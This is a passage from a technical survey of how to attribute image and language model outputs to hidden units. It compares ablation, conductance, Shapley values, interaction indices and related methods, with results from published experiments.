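| Score | min(*h*, 1), *h* = 2 | max(*h* − 1, 0), *h* = 1.1 | What a layer's scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1.1 | No fixed total |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.09 | No fixed total |
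| Conductance, Neuron Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.1 | *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*) |
| LRP | 1 | 0.1 | *F*(*x*) |
| True change | 1 | 0.1 | |

### When the logit is a weighted sum

The last step of GoogLeNet, like that of many classifiers, is a weighted sum:

*F* = *b* + Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of unit *j* for the class and *b* is a constant. The gradient for unit *j* is *w*ⱼ whatever the activations are, so gradient times activation is *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ. This is exactly how much the logit falls if the activation goes to zero. It is exact for groups too, because the effects of removing several units simply add up.

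The result depends on using zero as the baseline. Conductance starts from a baseline image, which may also activate the unit, and in this layer it equals *w*ⱼ · [*h*ⱼ(*x*) − *h*ⱼ(*x′*)]. Suppose the weight is 2, the activation is 3 for the photograph, and the activation is 1 for a black image. Gradient times activation is then 6 and conductance is 4. Both are correct, but they differ because gradient times activation compares the unit's activation for the photograph with zero, while conductance compares it with the activation for the black image. A channel that responds to darkness could have a negative conductance for a class it supports, because the photograph activates it less than the black image does.

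Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, extended the linear result from channels to concepts, such as those found by matrix factorisation. They write the activations of this layer as a combination of concept directions *v*ᵢ with strengths *u*ᵢ. Removing concept *i* then lowers the logit by

*u*ᵢ · (*v*ᵢ · *w*),

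where *w* is the class's list of weights and *v*ᵢ · *w* is the effect of one unit of the concept.

Fel and colleagues considered three tests of a concept score. Deletion removes concepts from the most to the least important and records how fast the logit falls. Insertion adds concepts back to an empty layer. Fidelity removes random sets of concepts and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in the logit. The researchers proved that four methods achieve the best possible result on all three tests, including a correlation of exactly 1 on fidelity. The four are gradient times input (here, the gradient times the concept's strength), Integrated Gradients, removing one concept at a time, and RISE, which averages the output over random masks. The first three rank concepts by the formula above, and RISE gives a rescaled version of it plus a constant.

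Other methods fail in this layer. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, don't account for how strongly the concept is present. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies, and since the gradient here is constant, it scores every concept zero.

The theorem is partly true by construction, because the tests zero out concepts and the winning scores equal the effect of doing so. It also covers only the logit computed from the concepts, which may differ from the original logit. When Fel and colleagues factorised the last layer of ResNet-50, the reconstruction had a relative error of 0.57. The theorem also doesn't apply to earlier layers, where many recognisable detectors are. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50, results on all three tests were better towards the output than in earlier blocks.

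### Testing scores by removing filters

Contribution scores for units below the last hidden layer are estimates, so researchers need to test them. They usually do this by ablation, setting a unit's activation to zero without changing the weights and measuring how much the logit falls. To remove a whole channel, they set its activation to zero at every position.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan ran an early study of this kind on GoogLeNet with 100 photographs from ImageNet, the dataset behind the standard recognition contest. For each photograph, they took the ten filters (channels) with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and measured the drop in the logit of the predicted class. They repeated this for the other scores and computed the correlation between score and drop. They also ran the comparison on 100 inputs to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

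| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The ablation test favours gradient times activation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge, so that score's high figures do not show that it is the best. The test sets one filter's activation to zero while keeping the photograph and every other filter unchanged, and gradient times activation is a straight-line estimate of the effect. Conductance instead follows all the units as they change together between the black image and the photograph. The test is better evidence against the other two scores, activation and internal influence. Activation gives almost no information about a filter's effect, and internal influence can have the wrong sign. In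 the review network, one of the factors that internal influence omits is mostly negative, which reverses many signs.

They also removed filters cumulatively, starting with the highest conductance, until the network's prediction changed. This took 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. These counts treat all label changes alike, so a change from Labrador to golden retriever, two of ImageNet's many dog breeds, counts as much as a change from Labrador to teapot.

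A third experiment, without ablation, selected a few filters for each of five classes and trained a simple classifier on only those filters. Averaged over four sets of classes, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, against 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and gradient times activation narrowed to 88% against 84%. These results favour conductance, but they show which filters carry information about a class, and the original network may not use all of that information.

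Leino and colleagues had better results with internal influence. They ranked the 4,096 units in a fully connected layer of VGG-16 and kept only the most influential, both positive and negative. For the "chainsaw" class, the reduced network recognized 71% of the images, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% for the best selection based on activation. The two papers may disagree because Leino and colleagues ranked units within one layer, while Dhamdhere and colleagues compared filters across nine blocks of GoogLeNet. Internal influence leaves out the size of the activation, which matters more when typical activations differ from layer to layer.

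### Predicting the removal of several units

Completeness guarantees that the scores predict the effect of removing all the units in a layer together, but not the effect of removing a smaller set. Shrikumar and colleagues tested smaller sets in a classifier of handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image. They reset these neurons to their black-image values, which match the baseline of the scores better than zeros do. They then compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

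Neuron Integrated Gradients was no more accurate than multiplying each gradient by the difference from the baseline activation. The two methods' errors differed by less than 0.2% in both layers. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network by fixed rules, had an 8% lower error in the first layer and a 43% lower error in the second. It took 15 seconds, while Neuron Integrated Gradients with ten steps took more than nine minutes. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Results from a small digit classifier are also weak evidence about large image networks, and Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the simple gradient method may do worse elsewhere because of saturation.

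Later methods such as Neuron Shapley and CODEC deal with groups more directly. Neuron Shapley averages a unit's effect over many combinations of other units, and CODEC identifies channels that contribute together. Concept deletion is also used to test FaCT, a network designed so that concept contributions add up.

### Units that matter to one class

Ablation can also show how a unit affects accuracy on a whole class of images. This effect is easy to miss in overall accuracy, because a unit may matter for one class and hardly affect the rest. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured the drop in accuracy separately for each class and summarised each unit by its largest drop.

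Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied this approach to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They removed each of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. They ranked the channels on training images and tested the ranking on new ones.

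For "ski resort", the four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The results of removing larger sets were:

| Channels removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty channels were thus nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts and mattered little for everything else. The pattern held for other classes. Removing the top 20 channels for each class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

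This is strong evidence that a class can depend on a short list of channels, many with recognisable meanings. It is less informative about attribution formulas, because Bau and colleagues ranked the channels by the damage their removal caused, not by an attribution score. The list also describes a class as a whole and may not apply to every image in it. For example, the tree channel presumably contributes little to the classification of a ski resort photograph without trees.

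### Gradient scores and sparse autoencoder features

More recent tests use sparse autoencoder features, mostly in language models. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared two ways to predict the effect of removing or strengthening a feature. One looks for features whose activation correlates with the answer across many prompts. The other uses the gradient. It predicts the effect of setting a feature to zero as the negative of gradient times activation, summed over the positions in the text.

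In one example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Removing the feature that a statistical importance method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, but the same pattern appeared in all four models they tested. Among removals that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear model fitted to the activations. The linear model scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong, and it used only the last position in the prompt.

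They also give a general argument for why correlations are not enough. Two networks can produce the same outputs for all the activations that occur in a dataset and still respond differently when activations move in a new direction. Statistics computed only from the dataset's activations and outputs cannot distinguish these networks, but a gradient can because it comes from the network's computation.

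The gradient's advantage depends on the size of the change. For small changes, its predictions were almost exact. For a change as large as the feature's highest observed activation, they still nearly always had the right sign. At five times that size, most predictions were wrong by more than half their own magnitude. This agrees with the 2018 results, in which removing one filter at a time was a small enough change for the gradient to predict well.

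### Activations that never occur naturally

Ablation is not a neutral test of the scores, because it sets a unit to zero, which may be an unusual value for that unit. If so, the later layers receive activations unlike those in training, and the classifier's performance may drop for that reason rather than because the unit's information is lost.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, measured how large the error can be. Some vision transformers have registers, extra lists of activations that belong to no image patch and hold information about the image as a whole. The researchers replaced the registers after every block of a small DINOv3 model and tested how well simple classifiers could use the resulting features:

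| Replacement for the registers | Image classification | Labelling of image regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Their average over many images | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Zeroing the registers makes them seem essential. The other replacements show that the model needs plausible values there but, for these tasks, not the values for the particular image. Replacement by an average can still reveal a real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues used an average to replace the list that summarises the image for classification, accuracy fell to 0.1%, as it did with zeros.

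Registers are an extreme case. Zero is a less surprising value for a channel after a ReLU, which often outputs zero on ordinary photographs. But setting one channel to zero may still create an unnatural combination of values. If a fur channel and an ear channel always respond to dogs together, then the later layers have never received fur without an ear. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for copying single activations from one input to another. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Some combination like this exists for almost every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

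Grant and colleagues call an unnatural activation harmless if it has no effect on the later layers, and pernicious if it triggers a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. A pernicious activation can make an experiment produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to test whether researchers could detect such cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones did little to help detect these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying the interventions that worked only through a hidden pathway.

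Liu and Chen had more success by restricting the later units to their natural ranges and measuring how much of the decision disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their ranges. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their natural ranges, so the problem may be uncommon. But these experiments replaced activations with other values instead of setting units to zero, and the test would miss pathways made up of individually normal activations.

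For image classifiers, a simple precaution is to repeat an ablation with a different replacement value. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) replaces the average activations of up to about 20 channels, one by one in order of gradient times activation, with the mean of all the channels in the layer. It measures a concept's contribution by how much the class probability falls as the channels are replaced, and the contribution is negative if the probability rises. The mean over channels avoids an artificial zero, but it may be an unusual value for a channel that is normally very active or nearly inactive. Parodi and colleagues' average, taken over many images for the same part of the network, is closer to what that part normally outputs.

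### Other units that compensate

Ablation can also underestimate a unit's contribution. Suppose the output is min(*h*₁ + *h*₂, 1) and both activations are 1. Removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Single-unit ablation therefore gives both units a score of zero, and so does gradient times activation. If the two activations rise together from zero, conductance gives each unit 0.5. A test based on single ablations would count these scores as errors, even though they are more sensible here than zero.

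Achtibat and colleagues found redundancy of this kind in a VGG-16 classifier that used a watermark to recognise safes. They took the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark in one photograph and set them to zero one after another. The network became less confident but still recognised the safe from other features. The watermark channels had contributed evidence, but the network could do without it, so someone who looked only at the final label might wrongly conclude that the channels had contributed nothing.

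Later layers can also change their response when an earlier unit is missing. Liu and Chen mention this effect, called self-repair, as a complication for any method that draws conclusions from downstream effects. The weights stay fixed, but later units receive different inputs, and some may become more active or stop suppressing the class. The measured drop is then the unit's direct effect minus the rest of the network's compensation.

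Removing units in groups can reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time misses. If two channels in Bau and colleagues' scene classifier could replace each other, both would have looked unimportant when removed separately. But removing all 492 lower-ranked channels at once lowered accuracy for "ski resort" by only 3.7 points, so redundant channels among them cannot have held much evidence that the top 20 lacked.

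## What the scores miss when units act together

Suppose a photograph sets two hidden units, *a* and *b*, to 1, and both have a baseline of 0. Unit *a* detects floppy ears and unit *b* detects a dog's snout. The rest of the network could combine them into a score for "dog" in several ways, including these:

- AND: max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0), which is 1 only if both units are active
- OR: min(*a* + *b*, 1), which is 1 if either unit is active
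- Sum: 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, in which each unit adds a half

All three networks output 1 for this photograph and 0 for the baseline. But if the dog's ears were out of the picture, the AND network would output 0, the OR network 1 and the sum 0.5. The usual contribution scores do not reflect this difference:

| | AND | OR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-integrated score of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
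| Shapley value of each unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from removing one unit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gain from adding one unit to the baseline | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second difference | +1 | −1 | 0 |

In path-integrated scores such as conductance, both units rise together from 0 to 1. The AND output stays at 0 for the first half and then rises, while the OR output rises and then levels off, but each unit gets half the credit in both cases.

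The second difference, *f*(1, 1) − *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 1) + *f*(0, 0), measures how far one unit's effect depends on the other, which researchers call an interaction. It equals the loss from removing a unit while the other is present, minus the gain from adding that unit alone. It is positive if each unit adds more when the other is present, negative if each adds less because the other can replace it, and zero if their effects simply add up.

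Gradient times activation gives each unit a score of 1 in the AND network, 0 in the OR network and 0.5 in the third, which equals the drop in output when that unit is removed. The scores therefore total 2 for AND and 0 for OR, although the output is 1. Such a mismatch is a sign of interaction or of a threshold, but in a layer with hundreds of units it doesn't show which ones are responsible. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) similarly criticizes single scores for input features, and proposes reporting a feature's effect on its own and its effect in context separately.

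### AND and OR in a trained network

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. In an altered prompt, Alice gives the drink.

Two effects were measured for each connection between two components of the model. The first, in the table's loss row, was the damage from inserting the altered prompt's value into an otherwise normal run. The second, in the gain row, was the effect of restoring the normal value in an otherwise altered run. A connection in an AND shows up only in the damage test, one in an OR only in the restoration test, and one in a sum in both.

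Further cuts supported this sorting. Cutting a second connection to the same AND did little extra harm, and cutting only one connection to an OR did little harm. For sums, the harm grew with each cut. ANDs typically joined components with different functions, while ORs almost always joined components with the same function, which apparently served as backups.

Sums contributed significantly more to the output than ANDs or ORs did, which favors additive scores. It is unclear how common each pattern is, because one search method found nearly equal numbers of the three and another found mostly sums. The sorting also depends on how many connections each test keeps, and a mismatch can make part of a sum look like an AND or an OR.

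### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, takes both the loss and the gain into account. Let *V*(*S*) be the network's output, or its accuracy, when only the units in the set *S* are working. The Shapley value of unit *i*, one of *n* units, is

*φ*ᵢ = (1/*n*) · Σ [*V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S*)] / *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|),

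where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*, |*S*| is the number of units in *S*, and *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets of that size. Put another way, switch the units on one at a time in a random order, record how much *V* changes when unit *i* joins, and average over all possible orders. With only two units, this is the average of the loss and the gain in the table, which is 0.5 for all three networks.

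Shapley values satisfy completeness. They also give zero to a unit that never makes a difference and equal shares to interchangeable units. They are difficult to compute exactly because *n* units form 2ⁿ sets.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated the values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with *V* as the network's accuracy on ImageNet. They switched a filter off by fixing its output at its average over a set of images rather than zero.

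Their program draws a random order, removes the filters in that order, and records each change in accuracy. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, it counts the remaining filters' effects as zero for that round. It also stops sampling a filter once it is clear whether the filter belongs in the top 100. This second shortcut comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in as few pulls as possible. In a smaller network, it cut the number of samples about tenfold, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling.

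Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30, less than 0.2% of the total, reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Many of the top filters are in early layers, so removing them damages the input to later layers. The drop in accuracy therefore does not show that the 30 filters classify images on their own.

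Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their value for a single class, leaving out those that mattered most for overall accuracy. For "carousel", "zebra", "police van" and "dumbbell", removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the class but left overall accuracy intact. One of the "dumbbell" filters responds to people with visible arms, presumably because such people often appear with dumbbells in photographs. The Shapley ranking was also more effective than a ranking by the effect of removing each filter alone, as you would expect if some important filters have backups.

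The comparison with conductance is less clear. Ghorbani and Zou had to remove twice as many filters to reduce accuracy to chance when they ranked filters by conductance instead of Shapley value. But they computed conductance from 100 images and Shapley values from 25,000, as a reviewer pointed out in one of the published NeurIPS reviews of *Neuron Shapley* (2020). When they used 25 images for both methods on the class "carousel", removing the top ten filters lowered accuracy to 20% with the Shapley ranking and 64% with the conductance ranking. This is better evidence for Shapley values, though it concerns only one class.

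None of these experiments shows which filters interact. The same NeurIPS reviewer notes that averaging over combinations can hide dependencies, so a unit with a Shapley value of zero may still play a significant role. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of two neurons that improve performance if both are present or both are absent, and harm it if only one is present. With performance *V* set to 1 in the first two cases and 0 in the third, adding a neuron lowers *V* by 1 if the other is absent and raises it by 1 if the other is present. The Shapley formula averages these two effects, so both neurons get a value of zero, even though removing either one from the full network lowers *V* from 1 to 0.

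*HINT* (2022) uses sampled Shapley values for a different purpose, to measure how much a hidden neuron contributes to recognising a concept. Neurons that are useful only in combination with others receive credit, but the scores don't identify those other neurons either.

### Scores for pairs of units

To display an interaction, a method has to give a score to the pair. The Shapley interaction index, as Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) define it in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, starts from the second difference in a given context *S*, meaning a set of other units that are working:

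Δ(*i*, *j*, *S*) = *V*(*S* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *V*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *V*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) + *V*(*S*)

The index averages this over all contexts of each size, then over the sizes. For the three networks above, which have no other units, the index is +1, −1 and 0.

With more than two units, these pair scores need not add up to anything useful. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) presents a version that satisfies completeness. The difference is easiest to see in terms of the Harsanyi dividend, the part of a set's joint effect that none of its smaller subsets accounts for:

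*w*(*T*) = Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*S*|) · *V*(*S*), summed over all subsets *S* of *T*

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) shows that both indices split these dividends among smaller groups. When limited to pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each unit its own dividend and splits the dividend of every larger set equally among the pairs in that set.

When all three units in the AND max(*a* + *b* + *c* − 2, 0) are at 1, the only nonzero dividend is 1, for the whole trio. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each of the three pairs 1/3, totaling 1, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2, totaling 1.5. In the opening example, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each unit 0 and the pair +1 for AND. For OR, it gives each unit 1 and the pair −1. For the sum, it gives each unit 0.5 and the pair 0. The scores total 1 for every network, and they make the three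 networks easy to tell apart.

Integrated Hessians uses derivatives instead of sets. It applies Integrated Gradients to the scores that Integrated Gradients produces, which gives inputs *i* and *j* an interaction of

(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *x′*ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ *αβ* · ∂²*F*(*x′* + *αβ*(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ d*α* d*β*.

The second derivative is the rate at which one input's gradient changes as the other input rises. In a ReLU network it is zero almost everywhere, because the network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, so the user must first replace the ReLUs with smooth curves. With very slight smoothing, the interaction is about +0.17 for AND, −0.17 for OR and 0 for the sum. The signs match those of the second difference, but the sizes differ because the method assigns more of the credit to the individual units. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found in *H-Sets* that the replacement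 curve used in Integrated Hessians produced noisy interaction patterns.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. The GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels has 139,128 pairs, and the network's 5,488 output channels form about 15 million. Computing even one second difference per pair requires a separate run for each pair with both units removed, and the Shapley indices require repeating this in every possible context. According to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a standard framework for computing such indices does not scale past about 20 features.

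Testing each pair of units in only one context takes less computation but can mislead. Deng and colleagues measured interactions between input variables in image, text and 3D-shape networks. Pairs interacted strongly when very few or nearly all of the other variables were present, and much more weakly in between. Removing two units from an otherwise complete network tests only the case where all the others are present. We don't yet know whether interactions between hidden channels follow the same pattern.

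### Interactions between hidden units

Most interaction methods were built for pixels, patches or larger image regions. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) masks parts of an image to compute Shapley interactions between them, and warns that the result depends on the value used to fill the masked area. Mehrotra and colleagues merge pairs of pixels that have a large second derivative into larger sets. These methods can show that two regions matter together, but not which hidden units matter together.

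Butler and colleagues applied their method, ProxySPEX, to hidden units in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The units were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. ProxySPEX switches off random subsets of units, records the model's output each time, and fits a set of decision trees to the results. It then extracts the most important interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions tend to come with smaller ones. For example, if three units matter jointly, some pair among them usually matters too.

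On a question-answering test, Butler and colleagues could remove more heads when they accounted for interactions between heads than when they used a purely additive model. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers. So in a real network, additive scores miss interactions that affect which units a person would choose to keep.

Additive scores may still be enough for finding the few heads that a skill depends on, which is an easier problem than describing how those heads combine. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the heads that matter most for arithmetic word problems in Llama 3.1 8B. An additive method with 300 evaluations did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, even though it searched all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because it normally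 uses 5,000 evaluations for a search of that size.

Fewer papers study interactions between named concepts. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) describes a classifier of encrypted internet traffic that computes its final score by adding terms for single concepts and terms for pairs of concepts. Several pair terms were stronger than many of the single-concept terms. This is direct evidence that concepts can interact, but the classifier was designed to include pair terms, and its concepts describe packets and timing rather than things visible in a photograph.

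*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for sets of concepts instead of assigning scores. It seeks minimal sets that guarantee the prediction if they stay unchanged, and minimal sets that would alter the prediction if they changed. Suppose the opening example's networks answer "dog" only when the score reaches 1. For AND, ears and snout together guarantee the answer, and losing either one changes it. For OR, either one guarantees the answer, and only losing both changes it. The sum gives the same sets as AND at this threshold, but would give the same sets as OR at a threshold of 0.5. These sets show what the label depends on, which may be what a reader most wants to know, but not how the network computed its score.

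Even when a method finds the right interactions, someone has to go through them by hand, which can be slow. *SPEX* (2025), which describes the predecessor of ProxySPEX, lists this among its limitations.

### Channels that contribute together

CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, looks for groups of channels without testing any pairs. Melander and colleagues used the channel contributions they had computed for 50,000 ImageNet images in ResNet-50. Each contribution is a channel's share of the highest logit, estimated by Integrated Gradients with ten steps. A sparse autoencoder then learns to rewrite the contributions in one layer as a combination of a few recurring patterns:

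*c* ≈ *z*₁*m*₁ + *z*₂*m*₂ + …

Here *c* is the list of channel contributions for one image. Each *m* is a "mode", a list of non-negative weights over the channels, and *z* is the strength of that mode in the image. The encoder sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The dictionary has three times as many modes as the layer has channels. Combinations of these modes reproduced an average of 85% of the variation in contributions.

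Computing the contributions for all 16 blocks of the network took about four hours on one graphics processor, and training each autoencoder took minutes. Different random starts gave nearly identical results when Melander and colleagues summed the modes associated with each class. This test is more forgiving than matching features one by one, which is how stability studies of other autoencoders do it.

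The autoencoder never received class labels, but many modes were strongest for images of a particular class. In the middle layers, modes made from contributions followed the classes more closely than either single channels or modes made from activations. Two modes associated with "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, and similar features in images of other classes.

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by removing channels from the network. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they found the mode that followed it most closely and selected the channels with the largest weights. In the ablation test they removed these channels, and in the preservation test they removed all the others. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels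 left, the network could recognise black widows but not other classes.

Across the 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified necessary and sufficient channels more reliably than activation modes, and removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate a class. The effect of ablation increased sharply between the sixth and seventh blocks. The method also worked for a broader category. Removing the channels of all the modes associated with dogs in blocks 12 to 15 eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and had little effect on anything else.

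The results were weaker for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer. Melander and colleagues treated the image patches as positions and each entry in a patch's list of activations as a channel. Removing contribution modes still harmed the chosen class more than others, but less selectively than in ResNet-50. One reason is that information can bypass individual parts of a transformer. Removing all the attention from one block, or all of the block's other hidden neurons, lowers performance by only about 10%. Another reason may be that adding up contributions over positions suits a transformer less well than a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere.

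The transformer also illustrated the difference between containing information and using it. For the activations that each block passes on, activation modes corresponded more closely to the classes than contribution modes did. But in the later half of the network, removing an activation mode hurt other classes more than the class it was supposed to represent.

Channels can contribute together without interacting. In all three networks of the opening example, each unit has a contribution of 0.5 whenever ears and snout appear together. An autoencoder trained on these contributions would put the two units in the same mode for all three networks, including the plain sum, where the units do not interact. The ablation and preservation tests do not show whether channels interact, because they measure the effect of the whole group. Detecting an interaction would require comparing that effect with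 the sum of the effects of removing each channel separately.

The mode analysis also kept only positive contributions, so a mode can show that stripes and hooves together support "zebra", but not that a saddle counts against it. Melander and colleagues describe this as a limitation to fix in later work. The omission matters because inhibition is very common in image classifiers.

### Units that matter because they are inactive

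Suppose a network computes the logit for "Irish setter" as 3*e* − 2*s*, where *e* detects a setter's ears and *s* detects a Sussex spaniel's snout. On each of two photographs, *e* is 1 and the logit for "Sussex spaniel" is 2. On the first photograph *s* is 0, so "Irish setter" wins 3 to 2. On the second *s* is 1, so "Irish setter" loses 1 to 2. The snout detector alone determines which breed wins. But on the first photograph, gradient times activation gives *s* a score of −2 × 0 = 0, so an explanation based on that score would include only the ears.

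Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept for a given image if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can do this with just a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and some other source of activation for the concept to suppress, which can be another concept or a constant. The neuron may then respond to "setter ears and no spaniel snout". If a ReLU follows, this is also an interaction, because the snout has an effect only when ears are present.

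To find out how common encoded absences are, Hesse and colleagues examined the last layer of three classifiers before the final class scores. For each channel, they took the 100 ImageNet images that activate it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch came either from a random image, from the image regions that activate the channel most, or from those that activate it least. The average activations were:

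| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches had little effect, so covering part of the image or making it look odd does not fully explain the drop to 0.94 in VGG19. Compared with random patches, the suppressing patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. In ResNet-50, suppression was strong in the first and last groups of layers and weaker in the middle.

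These counts are less dramatic than they sound because the definition is broad. Almost any unit with a negative weight will have something that lowers its activation, and a significant effect can be small. Still, the examples suggest that the suppression has a use, since channels that support one class were often suppressed by features of a similar one. Leonbergers, for example, suppress a channel for Border collies. Hesse and colleagues chose the clearest patches by hand for these examples, and the full sets were more mixed.

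They also tested whether suppression affects the final label. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the border. The label changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. Most of that effect probably came from the patches' own content, since a patch that shows another animal is evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any neuron from becoming more active than before, so that the patches could only suppress activity, the label still changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches.

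The remedy is to attribute the same class score on images of other classes. On a photograph of a spaniel, the snout detector is active and contributes −2 to "Irish setter". Hesse and colleagues call this non-target attribution. They demonstrated it with a small network trained to tell whether an image contains a green pixel. For the answer "no green pixel", Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels in images without a green pixel. On images that did contain one, it correctly gave the green pixel a negative share. Their maps divide the score among pixels, but the same calculation works for hidden units.

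A similar change to feature visualisation is to generate an image that minimises a neuron's activation before the ReLU, instead of one that raises it. The image shows what the neuron's activity rules out.

Computing every class score on images of every other class is impractical for ImageNet, so Hesse and colleagues instead used the ten images that contain each channel's least activating patches. Negative attribution averaged 178 on these images and 112 on random ones. The high figure for random images suggests that negative shares are common and partly noise, so a negative share does not prove that an absence matters. The researchers recommend checking it against the suppressing images.

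Changing the baseline is another way to give an inactive unit some credit. If the spaniel detector's baseline is its average activation over many dogs, say 0.5, its contribution on the setter photograph is −2 × (0 − 0.5) = +1. The explanation then includes the missing snout, but relative to an average dog. Every other detector that is less active than usual also gets a score, even if no one would consider its inactivity a reason for the decision.

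### Whether path dependence undermines attribution

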